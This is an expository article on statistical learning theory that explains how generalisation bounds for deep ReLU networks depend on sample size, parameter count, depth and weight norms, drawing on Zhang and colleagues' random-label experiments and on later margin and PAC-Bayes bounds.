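# Generalisation bounds for deep networks: how they scale with sample size and number of parameters

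## What does a generalisation bound promise?

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained predictor can do on new data than on its training data. Such theorems belong to statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule learned from examples also works on new cases. The theory's modern form goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis from the late 1960s on, and to Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Many deep neural networks have far more adjustable parameters than training examples, and for these the older theorems often give limits so loose that they rule out no possible error rate. It therefore matters how a bound changes with the number of training examples, n, and the number of parameters, W, and whether it gives a useful figure at realistic sizes.

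### Networks and their errors

A feedforward network computes its output in L layers. Layer i multiplies its input vector z by a matrix of weights A_i and adds a vector of constants b_i, called biases. Every layer but the last then applies a nonlinear function to each entry, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With ReLU, each of these layers computes ReLU(A_i z + b_i). The weights and biases together are the W parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss on the n examples, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The architecture, meaning the number of layers and their widths, determines the function class H, which is the set of functions the network computes for some setting of its parameters.

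In an example adapted from Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005), a small network predicts from air pressure and cloud cover whether it will rain. It has one hidden layer of three units, so L = 2 and W = 13 (six weights and three biases in the first layer, three weights and one bias in the second). The loss is 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. Suppose that after training on 100 days the network gets 5 of them wrong, and that it would get 20% of new days wrong. Its training error, the average loss on the sample, is 5%. Its true error, the expected loss on a new example, is 20%, though nobody can observe this directly. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two, here 15 percentage points. Air pressure and cloud cover do not fully determine whether it rains, so even the best possible rule makes mistakes, say on 12% of days. The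 network's excess risk is its true error minus that of the best rule, here 8 percentage points.

Generalisation bounds assume that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that new cases come from the same distribution. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his model. Weather on consecutive days clearly violates it, though weather on well-separated days comes reasonably close to being independent.

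### From one function to a finite class

Take first a single function that somebody fixes before seeing any data. Its losses on the n examples behave like n flips of a coin whose bias is the true error, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how far such an average can stray. The chance that the training error falls short of the true error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the failure probability one is willing to accept, and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

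true error ≤ training error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

A trained network does not satisfy the premise. Seldin (2025) explains in *Machine Learning* that a training example and a new example are interchangeable for a function fixed in advance. Training destroys this symmetry, because different training examples would have produced a different function. Seldin's extreme case is a classifier that predicts from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd date. There are 2n students, the sample has n students, and the function class contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers. Some function in the class therefore always fits the sample perfectly. It can only guess for the students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total, so its true error is at least one quarter while its training error is zero.

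The remedy is to ask that no function in the class have a misleading training error, since the guarantee then covers whichever one training selects. Let H contain |H| functions. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance that some function in H has a gap of ε or more is at most |H|e^(−2nε²). Solving again for ε gives the finite-class bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H satisfies

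true error ≤ training error + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The allowance depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. With n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, it is 1.2 percentage points for one fixed function and 2.9 points for a class of a million functions. In the birthday example, |H| is 2^(2n), so the allowance is at least 83 points however large n is. The bound is consistent with the true error but too loose to be useful.

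A network's class is also finite on a computer. If each of the rain network's 13 parameters uses 32 bits, there are at most 2^416 different networks. The allowance is then about 12 points at n = 10,000 and more than 100 points at n = 100. Learning theorists call a bound above 100% vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 100% anyway.

### Unequal weights and short descriptions

The union bound as used above splits the failure probability δ equally among the functions, but nothing requires equal shares. Give each function h a weight π(h), with weights that add up to at most one, and allot it the share π(h)δ. The same two steps then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h has a gap of at most

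√( (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Equal weights of 1/|H| give the finite-class bound. Unequal weights extend the bound to countably infinite classes and can make it tighter for functions that seemed plausible beforehand. The weights must be chosen before seeing the data, because Hoeffding's inequality requires each function's share of the failure probability to be independent of the sample.

A code is a natural way to choose the weights. Suppose a language fixed in advance describes functions by strings of bits, and no complete description is the beginning of another. The weights 2^(−b), where b is the length of a function's description, then add up to at most one, and ln(1/π(h)) becomes b ln 2, which gives the Occam bound. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains intuitively that a substantially wrong function is unlikely to agree with many independent examples, and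 that few functions have short descriptions, so there are few chances for a wrong one to agree by luck. A function with a 1,000-bit description has an allowance of about 19 points at n = 10,000 and about 6 points at n = 100,000.

This formula does not include the number of parameters or the size of the class, a point Wilson (2025) emphasises in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. One can train a large network with any method, compress it, and use the size of the compressed file (plus a small term for marking where the file ends) as b. The bound is good when the file is small and the training error is low.

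Langford's rain example shows how much an error interval widens when the predictor is chosen using the training data. A forecaster that always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If those days were not used to choose it, its true error lies between 26% and 50%, with a failure probability of 10%. If they were, and the forecaster was given a weight of 0.1 beforehand, the interval widens to between 22% and 54%. Langford also proves that for any choice of weights there are learning problems on which the Occam bound is nearly exact, so a substantially tighter bound requires further information about the problem.

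### Infinite classes

A network with real-valued weights can represent uncountably many functions, so the union bound over the class no longer works. The goal is still uniform convergence, meaning that with high probability the training error is close to the true error for every function in the class at once. The finite-class bound is the simplest example. For infinite classes, several methods replace the count |H| with a finite quantity.

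One way to apply the union bound to an infinite class of functions is to count the distinct labellings the class can produce on a sample. This uses a second sample of n examples, called the "ghost sample". If a function's training error is far below its true error, it is most likely also far below its error on the ghost sample, so it is enough to compare its errors on the two samples. A class of binary classifiers can label the combined 2n points in only finitely many ways, so the union bound can run over those labellings. How fast their number grows with n depends on the VC dimension, which most parameter-counting bounds use.

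Covering numbers deal with functions whose loss varies continuously. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within distance ε of one of them. Suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1, and distance means the largest difference in loss on any example. Apply the finite-class bound to the N(ε) representatives. Moving from a function to its representative changes the true error by at most ε, and moving back changes the training error by at most ε, so every function in the class has a gap of at most

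2ε + √( (ln N(ε) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

A finer cover shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The smallest cover of a ball of radius 1 in W dimensions at distance ε has between (1/ε)^W and (1 + 2/ε)^W points, so when small changes in the parameters make only small changes in the loss, ln N(ε) grows roughly in proportion to W. This is one way the number of parameters enters a bound.

Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match noise on the data themselves. Attach to each training example an independent random sign σ_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and look for the function whose losses line up best with the signs:

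Rad = the average, over samples and signs, of the largest value over H of |(1/n) Σ σ_i · loss_i|.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a bound for two-way classification. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a gap of at most 2·Rad + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ). This improves on a worst-case count because Rad depends on the actual distribution of the data. The bound is also fairly tight, since *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) shows that for bounded losses the largest gap in the class concentrates tightly around its average, which is close to the Rademacher complexity. However, if the class can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample, some function errs exactly where the random signs in Rad are +1. Rad is then at least one half, and the bound is vacuous at any n. This happens with a network large enough to fit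 arbitrary labels, unless its class is restricted, for example by limiting the size of the weights.

### Slow and fast rates

Most of the bounds so far shrink like 1/√n, so halving the allowance takes four times as many examples. This rate comes from the ordinary fluctuation of averages. If a coin lands heads with probability p, the observed frequency of heads over n flips typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). This difference is much smaller for p near zero than for p near 1/2, but the Hoeffding bound doesn't reflect that because it has to hold for every p.

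When the training error is exactly zero a direct argument does better. A function with true error above ε gets n independent examples all right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The union bound over H then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

for every function that makes no training mistakes. For a million functions and 10,000 examples this is 0.17%, against 2.9% from the slow bound. Between the two cases the change is smooth. Seldin derives a bound for one fixed function with training error p̂ in which the allowance is √( 2p̂ ln(1/δ)/n ) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n, so the slow term fades as p̂ approaches zero.

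A small gap does not make a good predictor, so excess risk needs separate treatment. The forecaster that always predicts "no rain" has a small gap but a true error of about 38%. Excess risk is the sum of approximation error, which is how much worse the best function in the class is than the best possible predictor, and estimation error, which is how much worse the trained function is than the best in the class. If training finds the function with the lowest training error, the estimation error is at most twice the largest gap in the class. Uniform convergence therefore also bounds excess risk, usually by the approximation error plus a term of order 1/√n. If training does not reach the lowest training error, the remaining difference in training error is added to the bound.

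Excess risk can fall faster than 1/√n even on noisy data. Suppose the best rain forecaster errs on 12% of days. Over 10,000 days, its training error will typically differ from 12% by about 0.3 points, so no theorem can bound its generalisation gap at a faster rate than 1/√n. But a nearly optimal forecaster usually errs on the same days, so most of the noise cancels in the difference between their losses. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) makes this precise with a variance condition, under which the average square of that difference is at most a constant times its mean. The excess loss therefore fluctuates less for functions closer to the optimum, which gives a bound on the statistical part of the excess risk that shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. Squared loss with bounded outputs satisfies the condition.

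One can often compute a gap bound for a particular trained network from its training error and some measure of its complexity. A rate for excess risk describes how error falls as n grows, under assumptions about the function to be learned, and often leaves its constants unspecified.

### The held-out test set as yardstick

A much simpler way to bound the true error is to keep some examples out of training and measure the error on them. The held-out examples are independent of the trained network, so we can treat the network as fixed and apply Hoeffding's inequality for a single function (Nagarajan, 2021, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*). With 10,000 test examples and δ = 5%, the true error is at most the test error plus 1.2 percentage points, for a network of any size and any training method.

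Sharper calculations give tighter limits when the error rate is low. For a network that gets 200 of the 10,000 test examples wrong, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 3.2%, Seldin's formula 2.4% and the exact binomial calculation, which Langford recommends, about 2.25%. If the network makes no mistakes, the binomial limit is 0.03%. Reusing the test set weakens the guarantee only slowly. If the test set is used to pick the best of 1,000 networks, the finite-class bound applies with |H| = 1,000, and the allowance rises from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

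Bounds computed from training data rarely come near these figures, but there are other reasons to use them. Langford points out that holding out examples leaves fewer for training, and that for some learning problems the missing examples make the difference between an error of 50% and none. He adds that a bound on the training data can guide the learning algorithm and help us understand the problem. A test score also doesn't show why the network generalises, or what would happen with twice the data or ten times the parameters.

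### What to ask of a bound

*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) lists seven requirements for a bound. One is that it should be non-vacuous, and as close as possible to the true error. A bound usually counts as non-vacuous if it is below 100% error, which is lenient, since blind guessing between two equally common classes gives an error of 50%.

Four of the requirements concern trends. The bound should fall with n at the same rate as the measured error, which for deep networks often follows a power law whose exponent depends on the dataset and only weakly on the architecture. It should be larger for harder data. With the same number of examples, the same network makes more errors on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) than on MNIST (handwritten digits), and more still on data with corrupted labels. The bound should reflect differences between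 architectures, including the fact that error depends only weakly on W once a network is large enough. It should also reflect differences between training algorithms.

The remaining two requirements are that the bound is efficient to compute and that it has a proof whose assumptions hold where the bound is applied. In Valle-Pérez and Louis's view, the purpose determines which requirements matter most. Someone searching for a good architecture might accept a less rigorous bound if it ranks architectures correctly. Someone deciding whether to collect more data mainly needs the bound to get the trend in n right.

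## What do bounds that count parameters say about a large network?

The classical bounds for neural networks depend only on the architecture, mainly through the number of parameters W. They use the VC dimension in place of ln|H| when the weights are real numbers and the class is infinite.

### The VC dimension

A class of binary classifiers shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, because a line can split three points in all eight ways, provided they do not all lie on one line, but no arrangement of four points allows all sixteen. Such a classifier also has three parameters (two weights and a bias), but the VC dimension does not always equal the parameter count. The classifier that outputs the sign of sin(θx) has one parameter, θ, and infinite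 VC dimension, because any number of points can be placed so that adjusting θ makes the sine positive or negative at each one as required. How d depends on the number of parameters W therefore has to be worked out for each kind of network.

A class of VC dimension d can label some sample of n points in all 2^n ways when n is at most d. When n exceeds d, it can label n points in at most (en/d)^d ways, which grows much more slowly than 2^n. The ghost-sample argument applies the union bound to these labellings and bounds the gap at order √(d ln(n/d) / n). *Deep learning* reports that a finer argument removes the logarithm. The remaining √(d/n) rate cannot improve without further assumptions, because for some distribution the largest gap in the class is of that order. Every method that picks a function from the class also has excess risk of that order on some distribution. If the class contains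 a perfect predictor, the rate improves to about d/n.

### Why depth multiplies the count

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, settled almost completely how the VC dimension of ReLU networks grows. Let d(W, L) be the largest VC dimension of any such network with W parameters and L layers. Then there are constants c and C such that

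c·WL log(W/L) ≤ d(W, L) ≤ C·WL log W.

Unless L is nearly as large as W, the two sides differ only by a constant factor.

The proof of the upper bound counts sign patterns layer by layer. It fixes m inputs and treats the parameters as variables. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of an input plus a bias, which is linear in the parameters, and the sign of this sum determines whether the ReLU passes it on or outputs zero. A layer of u units thus has um signs for the m inputs. By a lemma that goes back to Hugh Warren (1968), M polynomials of degree D in V variables can produce at most 2(2eMD/V)^V sign patterns. The first layer's signs therefore divide the parameter space into a limited number of regions. Within a region, each first-layer unit stays either on or off for each input, so its output is a fixed polynomial in the parameters. The second layer's weighted sums are then polynomials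 of degree two, and the lemma limits how many smaller regions their signs can divide each region into.

Repeating this through all L layers gives a product of L factors. The exponent of the factor for layer i is the number of parameters in layers 1 to i, because all of them affect what layer i computes. The exponents add up to at most WL. The network can shatter m points only if the product is at least 2^m, which requires m to be at most of order WL log W.

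The bound depends on depth because a first-layer parameter contributes L times to the count and a last-layer parameter only once. If step functions replace the ReLUs, the signs in a region completely determine a layer's outputs. The polynomials for later layers then do not depend on the parameters of earlier layers, so the VC dimension is of order W log W at any depth.

For the lower bound, Bartlett and colleagues build a network that stores labels in the digits of its weights, a technique called bit extraction. The points to shatter are pairs (j, i), with j running from 1 to k and i from 1 to b. Any labelling of these points is a k-by-b table of zeros and ones, and row j can be stored as the binary digits of a single weight. For input (j, i), the first layer selects the j-th weight, the following layers extract its digits, and the network outputs digit i. A block of five layers can extract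 r digits at once, using a number of units that grows like 2^r. With r equal to half of log₂(W/L), the network stays within W parameters and reads about L log(W/L) digits from each of about W weights. The factor L arises because a deeper network can read more digits from each weight.

The construction needs weights of very high precision. If each weight has 32 bits, a network with W weights can represent at most 2^(32W) functions. Shattering d points requires 2^d functions, so the network can shatter at most 32W points, however deep it is.

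### How many examples the bounds ask for

Putting the VC dimension into the bound gives a gap of order

√( WL log W / n ).

For the bound to be informative, n must exceed WL log W by some constant factor, and so it must exceed the number of parameters. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, calls it well established that for well-behaved classes the number of examples needed is proportional to the number of parameters. His version covers predictors that fit the training data with a margin γ. The weights lie between −B and B, and a change in the weights changes the output by at most K times as much. The expected error is then at most of order

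( W ln(KB/γ) + ln n ) / n.

The proof covers the class with (KB/γ)^O(W) functions and then applies the argument for predictors that make no training mistakes. K depends on the depth L because each layer can amplify a change made in an earlier one. K can therefore grow exponentially with L, and ln K in proportion to L.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with three hidden layers of 512 units that learns to classify the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Each image supplies 2,352 inputs (28 × 28 pixels in three colours), so W is 1,735,178, or about 35 parameters per image. At 32 bits a weight, ln|H| is 32 × 1,735,178 × ln 2, about 38.5 million. The finite-class bound on the gap is then √(38.5 million / 100,000), which is about 19.6, or 1,960 percentage points. The bound would fall to 100 points with about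 19 million images and to 10 points with about 1.9 billion.

The VC dimension does not help here. For the same network with a single output, the explicit constants in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues give an upper limit of about 116 million on d, roughly twice the 55.5 million from counting bits. Trained without regularisation, the network classifies all its training images correctly but only 52.39% of the test images, a gap of about 48 points. That is a poor result for CIFAR-10, but the bound from counting bits is forty times as large as the gap.

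### Networks that fit random labels

Loose constants might explain this mismatch, and a sharper count might remove it. Zhang and colleagues tested a more basic possibility, that large networks generalise because their architecture or regularisation keeps them from fitting arbitrary data. They replaced the label of every training image with a random one and trained the same networks again. The new labels had no relation to the images, so there was no pattern to learn.

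On CIFAR-10 they trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. They also trained Inception without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network during training, and fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. All the networks were trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. The explicit regularisers were weight decay, which penalises large weights, and, for AlexNet and Inception with batch normalisation, random cropping of the training images. The runs with random labels used the same settings with these regularisers off. The table gives accuracies in percent.

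| Network | W | Test, true labels, regularisers on | Test, true labels, regularisers off | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 83.00 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
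| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

With true labels and no regularisers, all five networks reached 100% training accuracy. They fit random labels equally well, but their test accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor.

When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as that fraction grew. The networks evidently used whatever signal the labels still contained while memorising the rest. They also fitted images of random pixels, and began to do so earlier in training than on real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because random images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes them easier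 to separate.

The result also held on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network, not tuned for random labels, reached 95.20% training accuracy on them and about 0.1% test accuracy, which is chance level.

Regularisers improved test accuracy, but the network still performed far better than chance without them. On ImageNet with true labels, switching off data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), weight decay and dropout (disabling random units during training) lowered test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, nearly doubling the error rate. With augmentation alone, accuracy was 72.95%. Regularisers also failed to prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. On CIFAR-10 with weight decay, Inception still fitted 100% of the random labels, and only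 AlexNet's training failed to converge. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

### How much a network can memorise

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights, where d is now the number of inputs, can fit any labels on any n distinct examples. The network uses d weights to project the examples onto a line, in a direction that gives each one a different position. Each of the n hidden units has its own threshold, set just below one example, so the leftmost example activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on. One can therefore choose the output weights from left to right, each correcting the prediction for its own example without changing the earlier ones. The thresholds and output weights account for the other 2n weights. For CIFAR-10 the total is 102,352 weights,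 about a twelfth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

In principle, a deep network can memorise its training data with far fewer parameters than examples. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, construct a network twelve units wide that fits arbitrary labels on n examples with only about √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors, if the examples keep a minimum distance from one another. The VC bounds show that no network can do this with substantially fewer. The construction again uses bit extraction. Each weight needs about √n bits, so the whole network still holds about n bits, and Vardi and colleagues prove that a network this small needs that precision.

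Ordinary training falls well short of these constructions. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured capacity by training a network from scratch on larger and larger samples until it could no longer fit all of them. They checked that each run had reached a minimum of the loss, to rule out failures caused by too little training. Their main data were 20 million synthetic images in ten classes. With random labels, the networks fitted significantly fewer images than they had parameters, though the number grew roughly in proportion to W. With correct labels, convolutional networks fitted more images than they had parameters, but fully connected ones did not. The parameter count is therefore a fair guide to how capacity scales within one family of networks, but a poor guide to the capacity itself. Zhang and colleagues worked far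 below this limit, with at least 24 parameters per CIFAR-10 image.

### Why no bound on the architecture alone can help

Randomly labelled images are also independent draws from a distribution, one in which the label does not depend on the image, so a bound that holds for every distribution must hold for them. Inception's gap on random labels was about 90 points, so any valid bound that depends only on the architecture and n must be at least about 90 points for this network at n = 50,000. The same bound applies to the true labels, where the gap without regularisers was only 14 points. Better constants or a different way of counting parameters cannot bring it below about 90 points, and neither can including the training error, which is zero in both cases.

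The Rademacher bound is also vacuous for these networks, because they can fit random labels and so their Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum. Zhang and colleagues tested networks on data with ten or more classes, but they expect the same result with two.

Some bounds that account for the training algorithm fail for the same reason. Uniform stability measures how much a trained predictor can change when one training example changes, in the worst case over all data sets. Those data sets include ones with random labels, so the measure has the same value whether the labels are true or random.

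A bound can still be informative if its value can differ between the network trained on true labels and the one trained on random labels. Such a bound depends on the weights that training found, on the labels, or on how the algorithm behaves on these particular data. The Occam bound, for example, depends on the length of the trained network's description. A network that fits 50,000 random ten-class labels determines all of them once the images are known, so for nearly all labellings its description needs at least about 166,000 bits. The resulting allowance is about 107 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous, as it must be for random labels. A network trained on true labels has no such minimum, and if it compresses to a much shorter description, its bound is much lower.

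Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured a quantity that behaves similarly, by comparing how many correctly labelled and how many randomly labelled examples each network could fit. The more correctly labelled examples a network could fit relative to randomly labelled ones, the smaller its generalisation gap tended to be, with a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for fully connected ones. This is an empirical pattern, not a bound, but it uses information that a count based only on the architecture leaves out.

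A measure based only on the first layer's weights would probably not distinguish networks trained on real labels from those trained on random labels. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, proved for normally distributed inputs that training on random labels aligns these weights, on average, with the main directions of variation in the inputs. They saw the same alignment with real labels in experiments on CIFAR-10. A network that memorises random labels therefore still picks up structure from the images. In some settings, networks first trained on random labels learned a new set of images faster than freshly initialised ones, but in others they learned more slowly because their later layers had become too specialised.

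*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the question to work by Peter Bartlett in 1996 and by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues in 2014, and credits Zhang and colleagues with sharpening it in 2016. For networks with smooth, S-shaped activations, Bartlett proved a bound that depends on the size of the weights entering each unit and not on the size of the network. Zhang and colleagues note that this bound does not apply to ReLU networks, and that its extension to other measures of weight size does not seem to explain their results either.

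## Can the size of the weights replace their number?

Later work on deep ReLU networks extended Bartlett's idea of limiting the size of the weights. This work builds on the linear classifier, where limiting the length of the weight vector removes the number of parameters from the bound.

### A linear classifier with a margin

Take a classifier that computes a score w·x from an input x and predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign of the score. Suppose the weight vector w has length at most M and every input has length at most B. For given random signs σ_i, the largest value of (1/n) Σ σ_i w·x_i over the allowed weight vectors is M/n times the length of the vector Σ σ_i x_i. The signs are independent, so the cross terms in its squared length cancel on average, and its average length is at most B√n. The Rademacher complexity of the scores is therefore at most

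MB / √n,

whatever the number of inputs.

Multiplying w by ten changes every score and no prediction, so a bound on classification errors has to fix a scale for the scores. The margin provides one. For this classifier it is the label times the score, which is positive when the prediction is right. Replace the count of errors by a loss that is 1 at margins of zero or less, 0 at margins of γ or more, and falls in a straight line between. The slope of this line is 1/γ, so the complexity of the losses is at most 1/γ times that of the scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed w then satisfies

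true error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + 2MB/(γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With M = 10, B = 1, γ = 1 and n = 10,000, the middle term is 20 percentage points, whether there are ten inputs or ten million. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trace the idea of large-margin linear classifiers to Vapnik in 1982 and the first rigorous bounds for them to John Shawe-Taylor and colleagues in 1998.

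The limit M has to be fixed before training, but ordinary training puts no limit on the weights. The standard remedy, described by Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, is to prove the bound for M = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, divide δ among these cases, and use the smallest limit that the trained weights satisfy. This loosens the bound only slightly and works for networks too.

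### Peeling off the layers

Each layer i of a network has a weight matrix A_i, whose size can be measured in several ways. The spectral norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can multiply the length of a vector. The Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The two are equal if A has rank one, meaning that all its outputs lie along a single line, and otherwise the Frobenius norm is larger. An h × h orthogonal matrix, which leaves the length of every vector unchanged, has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm √h.

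Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, used an argument known as peeling, which removes one layer at a time. Let M_i limit the Frobenius norm of layer i. As in the linear case, the best choice of the last layer contributes a factor M_L, multiplied by the length of a signed sum of the previous layer's outputs. Those outputs have passed through a ReLU, and a general result called the contraction principle allows one to drop the ReLU at the price of a factor 2. The same problem then remains for a network with one layer fewer. After L rounds, the bound on the gap is of order

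2^L · B · M_1 M_2 ⋯ M_L / (γ√n).

Width no longer appears in the bound, but the factor 2^L grows with depth even if every M_i is 1. At ten layers it is 1,024, and offsetting it takes about a million times as many examples. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) expresses the same result as a capacity proportional to the product of 4‖A_i‖_F² over the layers, divided by γ². The choice of norm also matters. Neyshabur and colleagues showed that limiting the sum of the p-th powers of all the weights can give a width-free bound only if p is at most 2.

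Golowich and colleagues kept the factors of 2 from multiplying. They peel the layers from an exponential, exp(λ · signed sum), and take the logarithm at the end. The factor 2^L then contributes only L ln 2, which becomes (L ln 2)/λ after division by λ. Random fluctuation in the signs adds a term proportional to λ, and the value of λ that balances the two gives

Rad ≤ B · M_1 M_2 ⋯ M_L · ( √(2L ln 2) + 1 ) / √n.

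At ten layers the depth factor is now 4.7.

In some cases depth should not matter at all. A ReLU network with a single unit in every layer computes the same functions at any depth, provided the product of its norms has the same limit. Golowich and colleagues therefore also proved a bound without L, of order

B · M_1 ⋯ M_L · √( ln(M_1 ⋯ M_L / Γ) ) / (γ n^(1/4)),

where Γ is a lower limit on the product of the spectral norms. If the Frobenius product is not much larger than the spectral product, at least one of the early layers must be close to rank one. Replacing that layer by a rank-one matrix barely changes the network, and all information then passes through a single number at that point. The layers after it form a function of one variable with limited slope, which adds little complexity however many there are. The price is a slower rate, since halving this bound takes sixteen times as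 many examples instead of four.

Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, removed most of the depth factor without slowing the rate. Let R(k) be the product of the spectral limits of the first k layers divided by the product of their Frobenius limits, with R(0) = 1. Sellke's bound is

Rad ≤ 15 B · M_1 ⋯ M_L · √( R(0) + R(1) + ⋯ + R(L−1) ) / √n.

If every layer is close to rank one, all the ratios are near 1 and the factor √L returns. If each Frobenius limit is twice the spectral limit, the ratios are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and their sum stays below 2 at any depth. Because the constant 15 is large, however, Sellke's bound in this example is smaller than that of Golowich and colleagues only beyond about 290 layers.

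### Covering the network, or adding noise to it

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky used covering numbers instead. They replace the first weight matrix by the nearest member of a finite collection, chosen so that the layer's outputs on the training inputs move only slightly. They then do the same for the next layer, using the approximate outputs as its inputs, and continue to the last. An error introduced at one layer grows by at most the spectral norm of each later layer. The size of the whole cover is the product of the sizes of the collections, so the logarithms add. The bound on the gap is, up to logarithmic factors,

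B · R / (γ√n), with R = ‖A_1‖ ⋯ ‖A_L‖ · ( r_1^(2/3) + ⋯ + r_L^(2/3) )^(3/2).

To compute r_i, we subtract a reference matrix, fixed beforehand, from A_i, add up the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors in the result, and divide by ‖A_i‖. The reference can be zero, or the identity for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input. With a zero reference, every r_i is at least 1, so the factor after the product is at least L^(3/2). The number of classes does not appear in the bound.

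Neyshabur, Srinadh Bhojanapalli and Nathan Srebro proved a similar bound in 2018 by the PAC-Bayes method, which bounds the error of a randomised predictor. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, set out the steps. Add independent Gaussian noise to every weight, and let U_i be the noise in layer i. If each ‖U_i‖ is at most ‖A_i‖/L, the output changes by at most

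e · B · ‖A_1‖ ⋯ ‖A_L‖ · ( ‖U_1‖/‖A_1‖ + ⋯ + ‖U_L‖/‖A_L‖ ).

The proof picks the largest noise for which this change stays below γ/4 at least half the time. The complexity term is then the sum of the squared weights divided by twice the noise variance, so a network that tolerates more noise gets a better bound. Noise in an h × h matrix has a spectral norm that grows roughly like √h, which brings the width h into the result:

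B · ‖A_1‖ ⋯ ‖A_L‖ · L√h · ( ‖A_1‖_F²/‖A_1‖² + ⋯ + ‖A_L‖_F²/‖A_L‖² )^(1/2) / (γ√n).

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky show that, up to logarithmic factors, this is never smaller than their own bound and follows from it.

Yi and colleagues replace the uniform noise with noise that has less variance in directions to which the output is more sensitive. If the sensitivity of a network with K classes has a suitable low-rank structure, K replaces the width in the formula, apart from a logarithm. This is a large improvement for a network with ten classes and 512 units per layer. Without that structure, their bound is weaker than the 2018 bound because it has h² under the square root instead of h ln(Lh). The product of spectral norms remains in both cases.

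These bounds divide the norms by the margin, and neither quantity is enough alone. Doubling all the weights of a ten-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies its outputs and margins by 1,024 but leaves its predictions unchanged. A bound that used only the margin would shrink by the same factor for the same classifier, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* points out that such a bound cannot be valid.

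Unlike bounds that depend only on the architecture, bounds that use the size of the weights can differ between true and random labels. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with both. The raw margins looked similar, but after dividing by R, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. This makes the bound larger for random labels, as it should be.

### How fast the product grows

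If every layer has spectral norm 3, the product of the norms is 81 at four layers and about 59,000 at ten. This factor alone means that the ten-layer network needs more than 500,000 times as many examples to get the same bound at the same margin.

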